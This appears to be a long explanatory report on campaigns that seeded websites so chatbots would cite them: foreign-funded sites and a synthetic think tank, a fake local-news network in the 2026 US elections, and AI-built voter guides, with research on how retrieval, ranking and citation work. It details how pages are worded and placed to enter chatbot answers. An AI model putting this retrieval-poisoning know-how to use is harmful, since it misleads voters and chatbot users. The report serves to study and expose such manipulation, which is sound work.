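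Drop Site also found that Microsoft's Copilot cited Parscale's sites, and disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis thought the campaign was working. Axios asked ChatGPT a question about Israel and Hamas, using language from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them. The tests used different chatbots and questions, so they don't contradict each other. Parscale's team told Axios that it was seeing success but declined to provide data.

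As with ChatGPT and the Beacon, the citation doesn't show that the page changed the answer, because Perplexity's answer might have been yes anyway. To find out, a tester would have to ask the same question many times, both with Allyvia available and with it blocked, and compare the answers. The wording of Drop Site's question also made a citation of Allyvia more likely, because the site publishes articles with titles such as "The Economic and Security Benefits of U.S. Support for Israel".

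The campaign targeted American opinion of Israel. In its June filing, Clock Tower X described the work as part of a nationwide campaign in the United States against antisemitism. The Quincy Institute describes a wider effort to win back support among conservatives, evangelical Christians and young people. Axios cites a Pew survey in which 60 percent of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53 percent a year earlier.

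The work had no evident connection to the Israeli election of 27 October. It began more than a year before that vote, and the monthly fee stayed the same from April to October. The sites' stated themes do not include American candidates, and federal law bars foreign nationals from contributing to American elections. Parscale also works for Republican campaigns, which makes him an unlikely builder of a local news network that mostly promoted Democrats.

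### The Hanover Institute

Israel also paid for a think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, again with Havas as the intermediary. The institute is the work of Piro Inc., a New York company that registered as a foreign agent for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. Politico first reported the arrangement, and The Jerusalem Post later examined the filings.

*124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) gives the institute's output in its title, while 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes more than 100 articles in under a month, with about a dozen appearing every few days. Both could be right if the nine days were not consecutive. The articles have no named authors, and their headlines are questions, such as "Why Is Israel Seen as the Aggressor?" 404 Media ran three of them through Pangram, a tool for detecting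 AI-written text, which classed everything except the bibliographies as AI-generated.

Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization" to companies that want chatbots to recommend their brands. Its work for Israel applies the same service to politics. Havas invoiced Piro for $1 million, of which $900,000 covered audience research, scripts, production, distribution and evaluation. The total comes to about $8,000 for each of the 124 reports, far more than it costs to have a language model write an article, so most of the money must have gone to other work or to profit.

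Like Parscale's sites, the institute names its registered agent at the bottom of every page, and Piro files copies of the articles with the Justice Department. projectosint's *Influencing the AI Source Layer* reports that when Politico asked ChatGPT and Perplexity neutral questions, both still cited Hanover on subjects including Gaza and antisemitism. projectosint notes that this shows only that the chatbots could find the material, not that it had entered their training data.

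In September, *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* (Thakker, 2026) reported on another website that appeared to be designed for chatbots. The filings don't always identify everyone involved. Targeted Communications, another American firm working for Israel through Havas, withheld the name of a consulting firm that received $750,000, according to Responsible Statecraft.

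## How pages are written so that chatbots will quote them

The Hanover Institute uses questions as headlines, and the American sites filled their pages with sentences that answer questions. Both resemble what a user might type into a chatbot. Daniel, of VisionHeight, told Johnson that the American sites were very well built to influence crawlers and models. Research on GEO supports that judgement about the sites' wording, but gives less reason to think their other features had much effect.

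### Two paragraphs about the same race

Take an invented election for the commission of Alder County, an equally invented place. A local newspaper might print this:

> The Alder County commission voted on Tuesday to delay a decision on the Mill Street apartments. Commissioner Ruth Castellan, who is running for a second term, said the developer had not shown how many of the 140 units would rent below the market rate. Her challenger, Paul Iverson, said the delay could cost the county a state grant.

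A seeded page might have this instead:

> Which candidate is better on housing affordability in Alder County? Ruth Castellan is the stronger choice for county commissioner for voters who care about housing affordability.

A voter asks a chatbot, "Which candidate for Alder County commissioner is better on housing affordability?" One simple way to score the two paragraphs against the question is Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together:

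J(Q, P) = |Q ∩ P| / |Q ∪ P|

Without filler such as "the" and "on", the question has seven words. The seeded paragraph has 13 different words, including all seven from the question, so it scores 7/13, or 0.54. The newspaper paragraph has about 30 different words and shares only "Alder", "County" and "commissioner" with the question, so it scores 3/34, or 0.09.

Search programs can also compare meanings. They convert each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. They usually measure how close two lists q and p are by the cosine of the angle between them, q·p / (‖q‖‖p‖). This helps the newspaper, because embeddings capture the connection between "apartments", "rent" and "housing affordability". The seeded paragraph would probably still score higher, because it covers only the question, while the newspaper paragraph also covers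 a vote, a developer and a grant.

The language model then has to write an answer. The newspaper doesn't call either candidate better on housing, so a careful model would have to describe what each said and leave the choice to the voter. The seeded paragraph has a sentence the model can repeat almost unchanged, but it gives no reasons and would be useless for a different question, such as what happened to the Mill Street apartments.

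The best evidence that this kind of matching works is Chen and Koudas's *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026). They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about home internet service in the United States every day for 90 days, and collected 143,249 answers with 396,188 citations. Pages on popular websites get more citations regardless of wording, so they compared only pages on the same site. A page whose best paragraph matched the questions one standard deviation better than another page's had 15.5 percent more citations. On sites that didn't belong to an internet provider, the difference was 25.7 percent.

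Pages whose titles matched the user's question received 14.1 percent more citations overall, but a matching title made no difference with ChatGPT, which rewrites the question before it searches. Hanover's question headlines may therefore increase its citations more in Gemini than in ChatGPT.

These are associations, and they come from questions about broadband, not elections. Chen and Koudas also used small models through the companies' developer interfaces, which may behave differently from the apps that voters use. They run the monitoring platform that collected the answers, and the questions came from work for organisations that use it. That gives them some connection to the GEO business, although their findings contradict much of its advice.

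### One sentence for every issue

Repeating the "stronger choice" sentence for each issue makes sense if each version is meant to match a different question. For each page, Chen and Koudas compared questions that had led to a citation with questions that had not. The questions that had led to a citation matched the page better in 88 percent of comparisons.

The match had much less to do with how often chatbots cited the page. When Chen and Koudas accounted for how many questions a page matched strongly, they could explain only 5.9 percent of the variation in citation frequency, up from 4.9 percent. A builder who adds a sentence about taxes probably improves the page's chance of being cited for questions about taxes but gains little else.

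Robinson, in *AI's Promise Is Real. So Is the Threat No One's Talking About*, urges organisations that want to counter misinformation to use the same phrasing everywhere, because AI and search "reward consistency". Robinson gives no measurements, and nothing connects the advice to the American sites. Repeating identical sentences is also risky, because search companies have long filtered out near-duplicate pages. That may be why the sites changed the wording slightly from one issue to the next, though a program filling in a template would produce the same variation.

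### What experiments on GEO have found

Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced generative engine optimization (GEO) in a 2024 paper. They took about a thousand questions, paired each with five web pages, and rewrote one page at a time to make it more appealing to a language model. One method gave the text a more authoritative tone, another added statistics, and others added references, smoothed the prose or used rarer words. The researchers then counted how many words of the model's answer dealt with the rewritten page, and reported gains. But the model received the same five sources before and after the rewriting, so the experiment could not show whether a rewritten page would be easier to find.

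Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tried methods from that paper on more than 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents. The material covered six areas, including news and debates on controversial questions. They recorded how early in its answer the model cited each document and defined the gain as

Δ = rank before rewriting − rank after rewriting

so that a document which moves from fifth citation to third gains 2. Most of the methods were largely ineffective, with gains generally close to zero. Moving a document higher in the list that the model received worked much better. This wasn't an exact replication, because the earlier experiment had counted words and not the order of citations. A rewrite could in principle win a page more space in the answer without moving it up.

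Puerto and colleagues also found that a method's gains shrank as more documents used it, because only one document can come first. If both parties seeded pages about the same race, some of the advantage would presumably cancel out. A network that backs one candidate doesn't have this problem among its own sites, since it benefits whichever one is cited first.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of success. Companies want them partly because they bring customers. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) refers to an analysis in which visitors from AI search were 23 times as likely as those from ordinary search results to buy something or take some other step the site wanted. That reason doesn't apply to the American sites, which didn't need visitors.

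*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) distinguishes between a chatbot choosing a source and taking language, evidence or facts from it. Using 602 prompts and 21,143 citations, it found a sharp divergence between how widely platforms cite and how much the cited pages contribute to the answers.

Chen and Koudas sent their questions to ChatGPT again, this time through an interface that lists the pages its searches return, to study the search step that the earlier experiments had left out. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. All 22,315 citations were to pages its searches had returned. It cited 43.8 percent of the pages its search ranked first, but only 3.5 percent of those ranked 11th to 20th. Among pages on the same website, retrieval explained 32 percent of the variation in citations, while all the page features together explained 2.8 percent.

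A high rank helps partly because the model receives the page first. In a separate experiment, Chen and Koudas gave the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and changed the order. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60 percent of answers when it came first and in 43 percent when the same source came last. Gemini's model showed no such difference.

A second set of 55 questions covered little-known vendors of business software. When ChatGPT cited an outside page that named a vendor, the odds that its answer also named the vendor were 39.7 times as high as when it cited no such page. For large internet providers, which the models had plenty of information about from training, the odds were 4.2 times as high. A candidate for county office or city council is probably more like the little-known vendor, so a single page could matter a good deal more in a local race than in a race for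 president.

### Labels that readers do not see

A web page can contain a block of code that describes its contents to other programs. The most common vocabulary for these descriptions is schema.org, which has a type called NewsArticle with fields for the headline, date, author and publisher. Browsers don't display the block, but search engines can use it to sort pages and decide how to present them. The site's owner fills in the fields, and someone promoting a single candidate can enter "NewsArticle" as easily as a newspaper can. A site that poses as a news outlet to readers would then pose as one to search engines too. The language model may never receive the label, because programs that prepare pages for a model often keep only the main text.

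GEO advisers often recommend such labels, along with blocks of frequently asked questions (FAQs) and summary boxes. Chen and Koudas show why this advice can look sound when it isn't. The table gives the difference in citations between pages with and without each feature. The last row instead compares pages one standard deviation apart in speed.

| Feature | Comparing pages across websites | Comparing pages on the same website |
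|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Author information | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| schema.org labels | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading | +11.7% | −1.1% |

All the figures in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right column are. Websites that chatbots cite more often for other reasons also tend to use the recommended features. FAQ blocks appeared on 43 percent of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and 23 percent in the least-cited quarter. This overlap may also affect the results of *AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior An Empirical Analysis of the GEO16 Framework* (2025), which scored pages on 16 qualities and called structured features a key determinant of citation.

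The result for FAQ blocks is consistent with the one for matching text. Putting a question and answer in a special box seems to add nothing, but the words inside it can still match what a user asks.

The evidence on hidden labels is less settled. Chen and Koudas found that on sites that did not belong to a provider, the group most like a local news site, pages with schema.org labels had 11.7 percent more citations than other pages on the same site. That estimate passed only two of their five reliability tests. They looked at schema.org labels of every type, so a NewsArticle label could still help a page get into a list of news stories.

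### Permission for crawlers

Website owners can state which crawlers they want to admit in a text file called robots.txt, a convention that dates from 1994. This example asks GPTBot, one of OpenAI's crawlers, to stay away from the entire site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

"User-agent" is the crawler's name, and the slash stands for every page. Other lines can allow or disallow access to particular folders, or ask the crawler to wait between visits. Crawlers can ignore the file. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) cites earlier research which found that the major AI crawlers generally obey it, but Perplexity's crawler made headlines in June 2024 for ignoring it.

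Johnson reports that all the American sites had robots.txt rules specifically allowing crawlers from the major US AI companies. This probably gave them little advantage over a site with no rules, since a crawler that finds no robots.txt file may assume it can crawl everything. Permission could matter more if a hosting company blocks AI crawlers by default. The rules are more useful as evidence of intent, because someone had to think about AI crawlers to write them, unless they came with a template.

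Other technical permissions are even weaker evidence. carlmiller.co's *AI Manipulation* describes an audit by the think tank Demos, which found that 98 percent of a Russian-linked operation's pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. That may be the common setting that lets search engines show excerpts of any length, which CyberScoop's article about the fake American sites also uses.

Reputable news sites are much more likely than misinformation sites to bar AI crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, classified using news outlet ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. In May 2025, among sites with a valid file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The reputable share had been 23 percent in September 2023.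 The three strictest sites, which each barred 54 crawlers, were regional newspapers, two in Arkansas and one in Tennessee.

BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* gives higher figures for top news sites. Seventy-nine percent blocked crawlers that collect training data, 71 percent blocked those used for retrieval, and 18 percent blocked none. BuzzStream sells marketing software to people who want publicity, including in chatbots' answers, but its figures are plausible because large publishers have more to protect and more staff to maintain crawler rules.

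The effect on a chatbot's choice of pages depends on how many there were to begin with. Suppose that n newspaper pages and s seeded pages are equally relevant to a question, and that a share b of the newspapers keep the chatbot's crawler out. The seeded pages' share of what remains is

s / (s + n(1 − b))

In May 2025, about 45 percent of reputable sites blocked ChatGPT-User, the crawler that fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. If a topic has nine newspaper pages and one seeded page, blocking at that rate raises the seeded share of the pages ChatGPT can fetch from 10 to 17 percent. If it has one newspaper page and five seeded pages, the share rises from 83 to 90 percent. In a data void, the lack of coverage therefore raises the seeded share much more than blocking does.

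Blocking may also matter less for Google's AI answers, the subject of most of VisionHeight's research. Publishers use the name Google-Extended in robots.txt to refuse some of Google's AI uses. It is separate from the crawler that supplies Google's search index, so a newspaper can block Google-Extended and still admit that crawler.

Reputable and misinformation sites also differ less in how often their servers actually block crawlers. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, 24.8 percent of reputable sites and 25.6 percent of misinformation sites appeared to reject them.

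### Sites that cite one another

Search engines have long treated a link from another website as a recommendation. If five or six sites in a state all link to one another, each has four or five such recommendations without a link from any outside site. Chen and Koudas found that pages with a link from at least one other website had 39.4 percent more citations than pages on the same site without one. The association was strong for Gemini but slight for ChatGPT. But they measured the links after the citations, so some pages may have attracted links because chatbots had cited them.

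Links between sites under the same control probably count for less. Search companies have spent years learning to discount them, and domains registered within minutes of one another should be easy to spot. The links could still help a crawler find new pages.

A chatbot that retrieves several of the sites may mistake them for independent sources, but their newspaper names may have little influence on it once it has retrieved the pages. Chen and Koudas gave models product descriptions and excerpts from outside sources, with the publishers' names either shown or hidden. Showing the names changed ChatGPT's choice of top products only 1.3 times as much as rerunning an identical prompt did, and Gemini's 1.6 times as much. A name such as the Wolverine State Report may do more to reassure a voter who glances at the link than to influence the chatbot.

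Among pages at the same search rank, ChatGPT had 1.6 times the odds of citing a page if its model could name the website without searching. A site created in September 2026 could not have had that advantage before the November vote. Daniel told Johnson that Perplexity nevertheless cited one such site, the Tarheel State Report, as its first source for an answer.

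## How a new page reaches a chatbot's answer through web search

The Tarheel State Report was almost certainly too new for Perplexity's model to have learned about it in training, so the chatbot must have found the page by searching. A seeded page has to get through several steps between a user's question and a search-based answer. Companies keep most details of their systems secret, but the general design is much the same across companies.

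### The decision to search

A chatbot doesn't search the web for every question, because searching uses more computing power and makes the user wait. A routing program first uses the prompt and its context to estimate whether the model needs fresh information. The Tow Center's article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes a case in which this step seems to have failed.

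In January 2026, within hours of the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Wired attributed the mistake to training data, which for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. The Tow Center asked the same question two days after the raid, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. The tests weren't quite equal, since news outlets had published far more by the second one, but ChatGPT is unlikely to have denied the raid in the first test if it had read any coverage of it.

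Perplexity also gave Wired a wrong answer, suggesting that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation. Perplexity's spokesperson said the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on the reply.

A seeded page can't reach the answer if the chatbot doesn't search. This helps voters little, because the chatbot also can't read real newspapers or the official list of candidates, and has to describe a 2026 race from older text. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports an outdated answer of this kind from a Washington Post test. Google's AI Mode, a chat version of its search engine, told a Maryland voter that Representative Steny Hoyer was facing a Republican challenger, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. The mistake looks like a failure to search, though AI Mode could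 also have found an outdated page.

### The queries

If the chatbot does search, the model writes the queries. It usually shortens the user's question and often sends several versions of it. For the invented race in Alder County, a voter's question about housing affordability might become "Alder County commissioner candidates 2026", "Ruth Castellan housing" and "Paul Iverson housing".

This rewriting removes some of the benefit of copying a voter's likely words, since terms such as "better" and "stronger" may never reach the search engine. But sending several queries gives a page several chances. If a page has a probability r of appearing in the results of each query, and the chatbot sends k independent queries, the probability that the page appears at least once is

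1 − (1 − r)<sup>k</sup>

If a single query has a 30 percent chance of finding the page (r = 0.3), four independent queries have a 76 percent chance of finding it at least once. Real queries about one race overlap, so the actual gain is smaller. The American sites were well placed to benefit from multiple queries because they had a sentence for every issue.

A company could exclude seeded pages at this step by limiting the search to sources it trusts, but the chatbot's answers could still be wrong. Amazon told the Post that its Alexa assistant is designed to draw on established sources for election answers, and named the Associated Press, Real Clear Politics and Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Schaul and Duncan found that Alexa+, the current version, gave the wrong congressional district for more than one in five addresses. It also wrongly listed New York Senator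 Chuck Schumer's seat as up for election in 2026.

### The index

The search engine answers queries from an index rather than the live web. The index records the pages that the engine's crawlers have already copied and the words on each. A page that isn't in the index can't appear in the results, however well it matches the query. This is an obstacle for a new site because crawlers are unlikely to visit an address that no other page links to.

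According to Bot Mutiny, NPR found that every site in the American network had a file called llms.txt, which lists the site's articles in plain text for AI systems. Alisha Ukani, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that most websites have no such file. The file is another sign that the network's builder had chatbots in mind, but nothing shows that it helped crawlers find the pages. Links between the sites could have done that just as well.

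Removing a seeded page from a search index is the most effective way to stop it, because this blocks the page for every question at once. But chatbots from different companies may rely on different search engines, so a page that one company has removed can still appear in another's answers.

Good pages can also be unavailable to chatbots. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that paywalled articles may rank high in an ordinary Google search but rarely contribute to chatbots' answers. The seeded pages were free. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) reports that ChatGPT could not access Ballotpedia, one of the best-known election references, with a staff of roughly 90, for part of the campaign. Two researchers who had led analytics for Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign discovered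 the problem. Ballotpedia's chief executive, Leslie Graves, said that faulty security settings had caused the block and that Ballotpedia had since lifted it.

### Ranking, and why local races are exposed

The search engine then ranks the matching pages. One person WTOP interviewed described chatbots as "doing traditional search", and said that a campaign has to appear in the traditional results before its wording can matter. Traditional ranking depends on how well a page matches the query and on the site's reputation, age and links from other sites. A fake newspaper created in September may match the query well, but it should do badly on the other three factors.

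In a local race, the match can be enough. Search engines have long given more weight to rare words than to common ones, often with a formula called inverse document frequency:

idf(w) = log(N / n<sub>w</sub>)

Here N is the number of pages in the index and n<sub>w</sub> is the number that contain the word w. In an index of 10 million pages, where 100,000 contain "housing" and 10 contain "Castellan", "housing" has a weight of 2 and "Castellan" a weight of 6, using base-10 logarithms. A page about Ruth Castellan therefore ranks above almost any general article on housing. If four of the ten Castellan pages are seeded, the chatbot will probably receive at least one, even if the search engine ranks all four below the other six.

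A presidential candidate's name appears on a huge number of pages, so the search engine has to choose among thousands of good matches, and it ranks them mostly by reputation and links. To reach the first ten results, a new page would have to outrank pages with stronger reputations and more links. In Alder County, there may be ten or fewer matching pages, so a new page could appear in the first ten without outranking any of them.

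Races for the House fall between the two, with some coverage of the candidates but much less on any single issue. The Kalamazoo Beacon, which described itself as "Reporting on Kalamazoo, southwest Michigan, and the issues shaping lakeshore communities", closely matched questions about Michigan's 4th District. Researchers disagree about how far data voids explain chatbots' use of propaganda in other settings, but a lack of competing pages is a plausible explanation here.

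WTOP also reports that chatbots are more likely to refer to local news articles than to national ones. This would help a fake local newspaper if chatbots favour local articles for their greater local detail, but much less if they favour them because of the reputation of long-established local papers.

Google has filtered spam for decades, but it still ranked at least one of the sites too high. According to Bot Mutiny, VisionHeight's report showed the site on Google's first page of results in early October, above Ballotpedia, when the site can't have been more than about three weeks old.

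### Reading, repeating and citing

The chatbot next fetches some of the highest-ranked pages, or takes stored copies, and gives the model their text or the passages that seem most relevant. If the model receives only one article from the Beacon, nothing in that article directly shows that the other 15 are also about Sean McCann. Retrieving more pages doesn't necessarily solve the problem. NPR found that each of the ten Democrats with a "local news" site was also the only subject of a second site, which published opinion articles urging people to vote for them. A search for McCann could have returned the Beacon, the opinion site and his own campaign pages, giving the model three sources that favoured him and perhaps none from his opponents.

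Some companies check the answer before they show it. Google told the Post that its systems automatically compare AI Mode's claims about elections with trusted data sources. This could catch a wrong district or a candidate who isn't on the ballot, although it didn't catch the claim about Hoyer. It would do little about the claim that McCann had the most detailed affordability plan, because no official database records how detailed candidates' plans are. For claims like that, it might work better to instruct the model not to rank candidates, or to look for each candidate's position before comparing them.

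Finally, the chatbot adds citations. In some systems the model marks the source as it writes, while others use a separate program to match finished sentences with pages. Neither method records which page caused the model to write a sentence, and both can choose the wrong page. Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT misrepresents publisher content* describes a test in which ChatGPT linked to a plagiarised copy of a New York Times article. When the testers asked for the source of a quotation from MIT Technology Review, ChatGPT named Government Technology, which had republished the piece. MIT Technology Review allowed OpenAI's search crawler, so blocked access doesn't explain why ChatGPT named the copy.

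Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* reports a later test that found similar problems in all eight tools. The tools cited copied articles and made up some links. Companies have changed their products a good deal since then, but the tests are still a reason not to treat a citation as proof of where a claim came from.

### How often chatbots cited the American network

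NPR's reporters wrote 37 questions and put them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search on 22 and 23 October. Bot Mutiny reports that ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network in 19 answers, or 51 percent. It cited a site posing as a local news outlet in 17 of these answers and the network's state-level sites in the other two.

ChatGPT also cited the Wolverine State Report in every answer about the five Michigan city council candidates the site covered. If NPR counted it as a state-level site, the reporters must have covered all five candidates in two questions, perhaps one for each council. Either way, the result suggests that the smallest races may be the most exposed, but five candidates are too few to establish this.

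The reporters asked each question only once, and they noted that a chatbot can answer the same question quite differently the next time. With 37 questions and a constant underlying rate, chance alone could produce a result anywhere from about 36 to 67 percent. A bigger limitation is that the questions weren't a random sample of what voters ask. NPR wanted to know whether ChatGPT would cite the network in races the network had covered. A voter in a district the network ignored had almost no chance of seeing one of its pages.

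Gemini cited none of the sites. It declined to answer seven of the questions, which leaves 30 answers at most. If Gemini had been as likely as ChatGPT to cite the network, the chance of 30 answers without a citation would be less than one in a billion. The sites also didn't appear on Google's first page of search results or in its AI Overview, the summary above the results.

NPR may have tested Google after the company had removed or demoted the sites, so the difference between Google's and OpenAI's results may not mean that only Google's systems recognised them as spam. VisionHeight found a site on Google's first page in early October and published its report on the 14th, eight days before NPR began testing. Google's spokesperson, Davis Thompson, told NPR that the company had detected a policy violation and taken "swift action". Google might have done this without VisionHeight's report,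 but NPR's test can't show whether it would have.

Thompson added that Google's AI features are built on its search ranking systems, which are meant to block spam and abuse. Google can therefore protect several products at once when it acts against a site in search. Until then, a site that gets past the ranking systems may appear in all of them. Johnson reports that most of VisionHeight's research dealt with Google's AI answers. VisionHeight was therefore presumably seeing the network's influence there before Google acted.

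OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that ChatGPT's search tools cite a range of sources so that people can "explore and make their own judgements", and that the company acts when it learns of problems. After receiving this reply, NPR ran one of its questions five more times, and ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon every time. If ChatGPT cited the Beacon only half the time for that question, the chance of five citations in five runs would be about 1 in 32, so the result was probably not a fluke. NPR couldn't tell what OpenAI had changed, if anything.

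The evidence for Perplexity is much thinner. Daniel gives only one example, the Tarheel State Report, and no count has been published of how many other questions VisionHeight tried. The example shows that Perplexity could retrieve the site, but not how often it did.

### The Ballot Brief

The Ballot Brief reached chatbots' answers the same way, but it did not pose as a newspaper. Its founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, told the Post that he had become frustrated with hunting for information about candidates and wanted to build a single place where voters could find it. He used teams of AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates from the web. He hoped from the start that both people and chatbots would use the site.

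The Post and the data company Promptwatch tested chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity. They chose an address in each of the country's roughly 3,100 counties and asked for a November 2026 voter guide that "lists every race and what the candidates say about the biggest issues". Duncan and Schaul report that ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22 percent of its answers and Copilot in 75 percent. The Ballot Brief was the most common source for Copilot and, in the September round only, for ChatGPT.

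It isn't entirely clear how many answers these percentages are based on. If all six chatbots had answered for every county, they would have produced about 18,600 guides, but Schaul and Duncan describe analyzing more than 3,000. The Post may have divided the counties among the chatbots, which would leave about 500 answers for each, still enough to rule out chance as the reason for the gap between ChatGPT and Copilot.

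The wording of the prompt matters more. Every prompt was a request for a complete guide to the races at one address, and the Ballot Brief is a directory of races and candidates. A question about a candidate's record on housing or the deadline for postal votes might lead a chatbot to different sites. The 22 and 75 percent rates therefore apply to requests for full guides, not to election questions in general.

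Ezrick said that Microsoft's AI systems had referred to his site more than 680,000 times in 30 days during September and October, or about 23,000 times a day. This suggests that Copilot relied on the site in actual use, not only when answering the Post's prompt. The figure doesn't measure how many voters were reached, since one person can ask many questions and one answer may refer to the site more than once.

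Two other small AI-built sites, DecodeTheVote and Smarter.Vote, also appeared regularly in the answers. Smarter.Vote's founder, Jacob Loukota, said AI bots had cited the site 1.7 million times, far more than the number of people who had visited. He thought chatbots cited it so often because it lists its sources, but said he hadn't planned it that way. A simpler reason may be that these sites had a page for almost every candidate, and few other free sites did.

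### Whether the guide was slanted

The Post reported errors in The Ballot Brief but did not report a partisan slant. Werdmuller worries about a rightward skew because of Ezrick's job at Rumble. That job is a reason to check the site's content, but it doesn't show that the content is skewed. An about page, apparently from an early version of the site, describes The Ballot Brief as nonpartisan and says it organises material by office, district and candidate and makes no endorsements. The page also promises that the site will point out gaps in the data and send voters to official tools.

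A site can follow that policy and still treat candidates unequally. The Post found that the profiles of some members of Congress lacked voting records and carried a note wrongly suggesting that the member had no campaign website. A chatbot comparing such a member with an opponent who had a full profile would have much more information about the opponent. The guide would be unintentionally slanted if these gaps affected one party more than the other, but the Post's articles don't break the errors down by party.

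Ezrick said he strives for accuracy and had changed several things about how the site works after the Post showed him its findings. He said he aims to give voters as much information as possible without being "their sole resource". He can control how much information the site provides, but Copilot's users would have to open other sources to avoid relying on it alone.

### Why the rates changed

The Post showed its results to OpenAI and then ran a second round of tests, in which ChatGPT's citation rate for the Ballot Brief fell from 22 to 4 percent. OpenAI said that it acts to improve the model's responses when people report problems. The drop suggests that the company lowered the site's ranking or told the model to avoid it.

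But Ballotpedia stopped blocking ChatGPT around the same time. Duncan and Schaul date both this and the Post's approach to OpenAI to "last week". Ballotpedia covers many of the same races, so its return could have pushed the Ballot Brief out of some answers even if OpenAI did nothing. The second round might also have begun before the block ended. Separating the two explanations would require comparing ChatGPT's answers from just before and just after Ballotpedia became available.

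Claude moved in the opposite direction. In the first round it mostly used established voter guides from non-profit organisations, but in the second it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief. Anthropic didn't explain the change. Microsoft said it was looking into the results for Copilot. These shifts between September and late October show how quickly a finding about chatbots' sources can go out of date.

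Chatbots also rely on AI-made pages for subjects other than elections. Mowafak Allaham, a doctoral researcher at Northwestern University, found that AI had produced 16 percent of the sources that chatbots cited on subjects including politics, health and the environment.

### Citations, errors and influence

A citation rate measures how often a chatbot links to a site. Whether the answers were wrong is a separate matter, since a voter guide can cite the Ballot Brief for the correct names of two candidates. Whether the site changed the answers is different again, and takes the kind of comparison that would settle the case of Perplexity and Allyvia. For a particular claim, such as McCann having the most detailed plan, the effect of a page is

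P(claim | page available) − P(claim | page removed)

Suppose ChatGPT cites the Beacon in all ten answers and makes the claim about McCann in six. If it still makes the claim in six out of ten answers with the Beacon removed, the page's effect is zero. If it makes the claim in only one, the effect is 0.5. The citation rate is 100 percent in both cases.

In NPR's five repeated runs, ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time but described McCann's plan as the most detailed in only some of them. Retrieving the page didn't guarantee that the model would make the claim, though it may have made the claim more likely.

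A chatbot repeating a site's unusual error is better evidence that the site influenced its answer than a link to the site is. ChatGPT placed an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district and cited a site called myvotega.com, which had the same mistake. ChatGPT is much more likely to have copied the mistake than to have made it independently. The site labels much of its content as AI-generated. Its owner, Kevin Cronin, told the Post that it was a small test site and that he was "just a guy with a laptop". He was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it, and corrected the error. Copilot's false statement about Senator Husted is similar evidence, because it matched one on the Ballot Brief.

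Chatbots also made many mistakes that nobody has traced to a bad website. In the Post's test, they gave the correct congressional district in about 41 percent of the guides. They named no district in 48 percent, and 22 percent of the districts they did name were wrong. Claude told a voter in Wyoming that Curt Meier and Ana Cordova were running for the US Senate, when Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction.

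The chatbots that cited AI-built sites most weren't always the least accurate. ChatGPT initially relied on them heavily, yet it was among the three chatbots that gave the fewest wrong districts, mainly because it usually gave no district. Claude was one of the two that were wrong most often, although it initially cited established guides. The Post's articles don't break down the errors between the two rounds, so Claude may have made some of its errors after it began citing the Ballot Brief.

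Citation rates can also understate a site's influence. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT cites only a small share of the pages it consults. A planted page could affect how the model describes a candidate without being cited, and neither NPR nor the Post would have counted it.

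## Whether the pages could also enter training data

The summary line of Johnson's article describes the American network's content as "designed to train AI chatbots to favor candidates". Web search alone can explain every documented case involving the American sites, but training-data crawlers could also copy the same pages, with the builder's permission.

### The dates

VisionHeight's 37 sites appeared on 15 September 2026, just over five weeks before NPR's test and seven weeks before the 3 November election.

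A model's training cutoff is the date after which its developer adds no new text to the training data. Any model released before 15 September has a cutoff too early to include these sites. A model released later could include them only if its developer had collected and filtered the pages, trained on them, tested the model and released it within seven weeks. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from web text, can take months by itself.

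Chatbots' knowledge is often much older than that. The version of ChatGPT that denied Nicolás Maduro had been captured in January 2026 had a training cutoff of September 2024, 16 months earlier. With the same gap, a model whose training data ended in October 2026 would still be in use in February 2028. Part of that gap is the time a model stays in use after its release, so new training data could reach users in less than 16 months.

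A company could also briefly train an existing model on recent pages. Nothing suggests that any company did this with the fake newspapers, so training almost certainly played no part in what this network achieved before the 2026 election.

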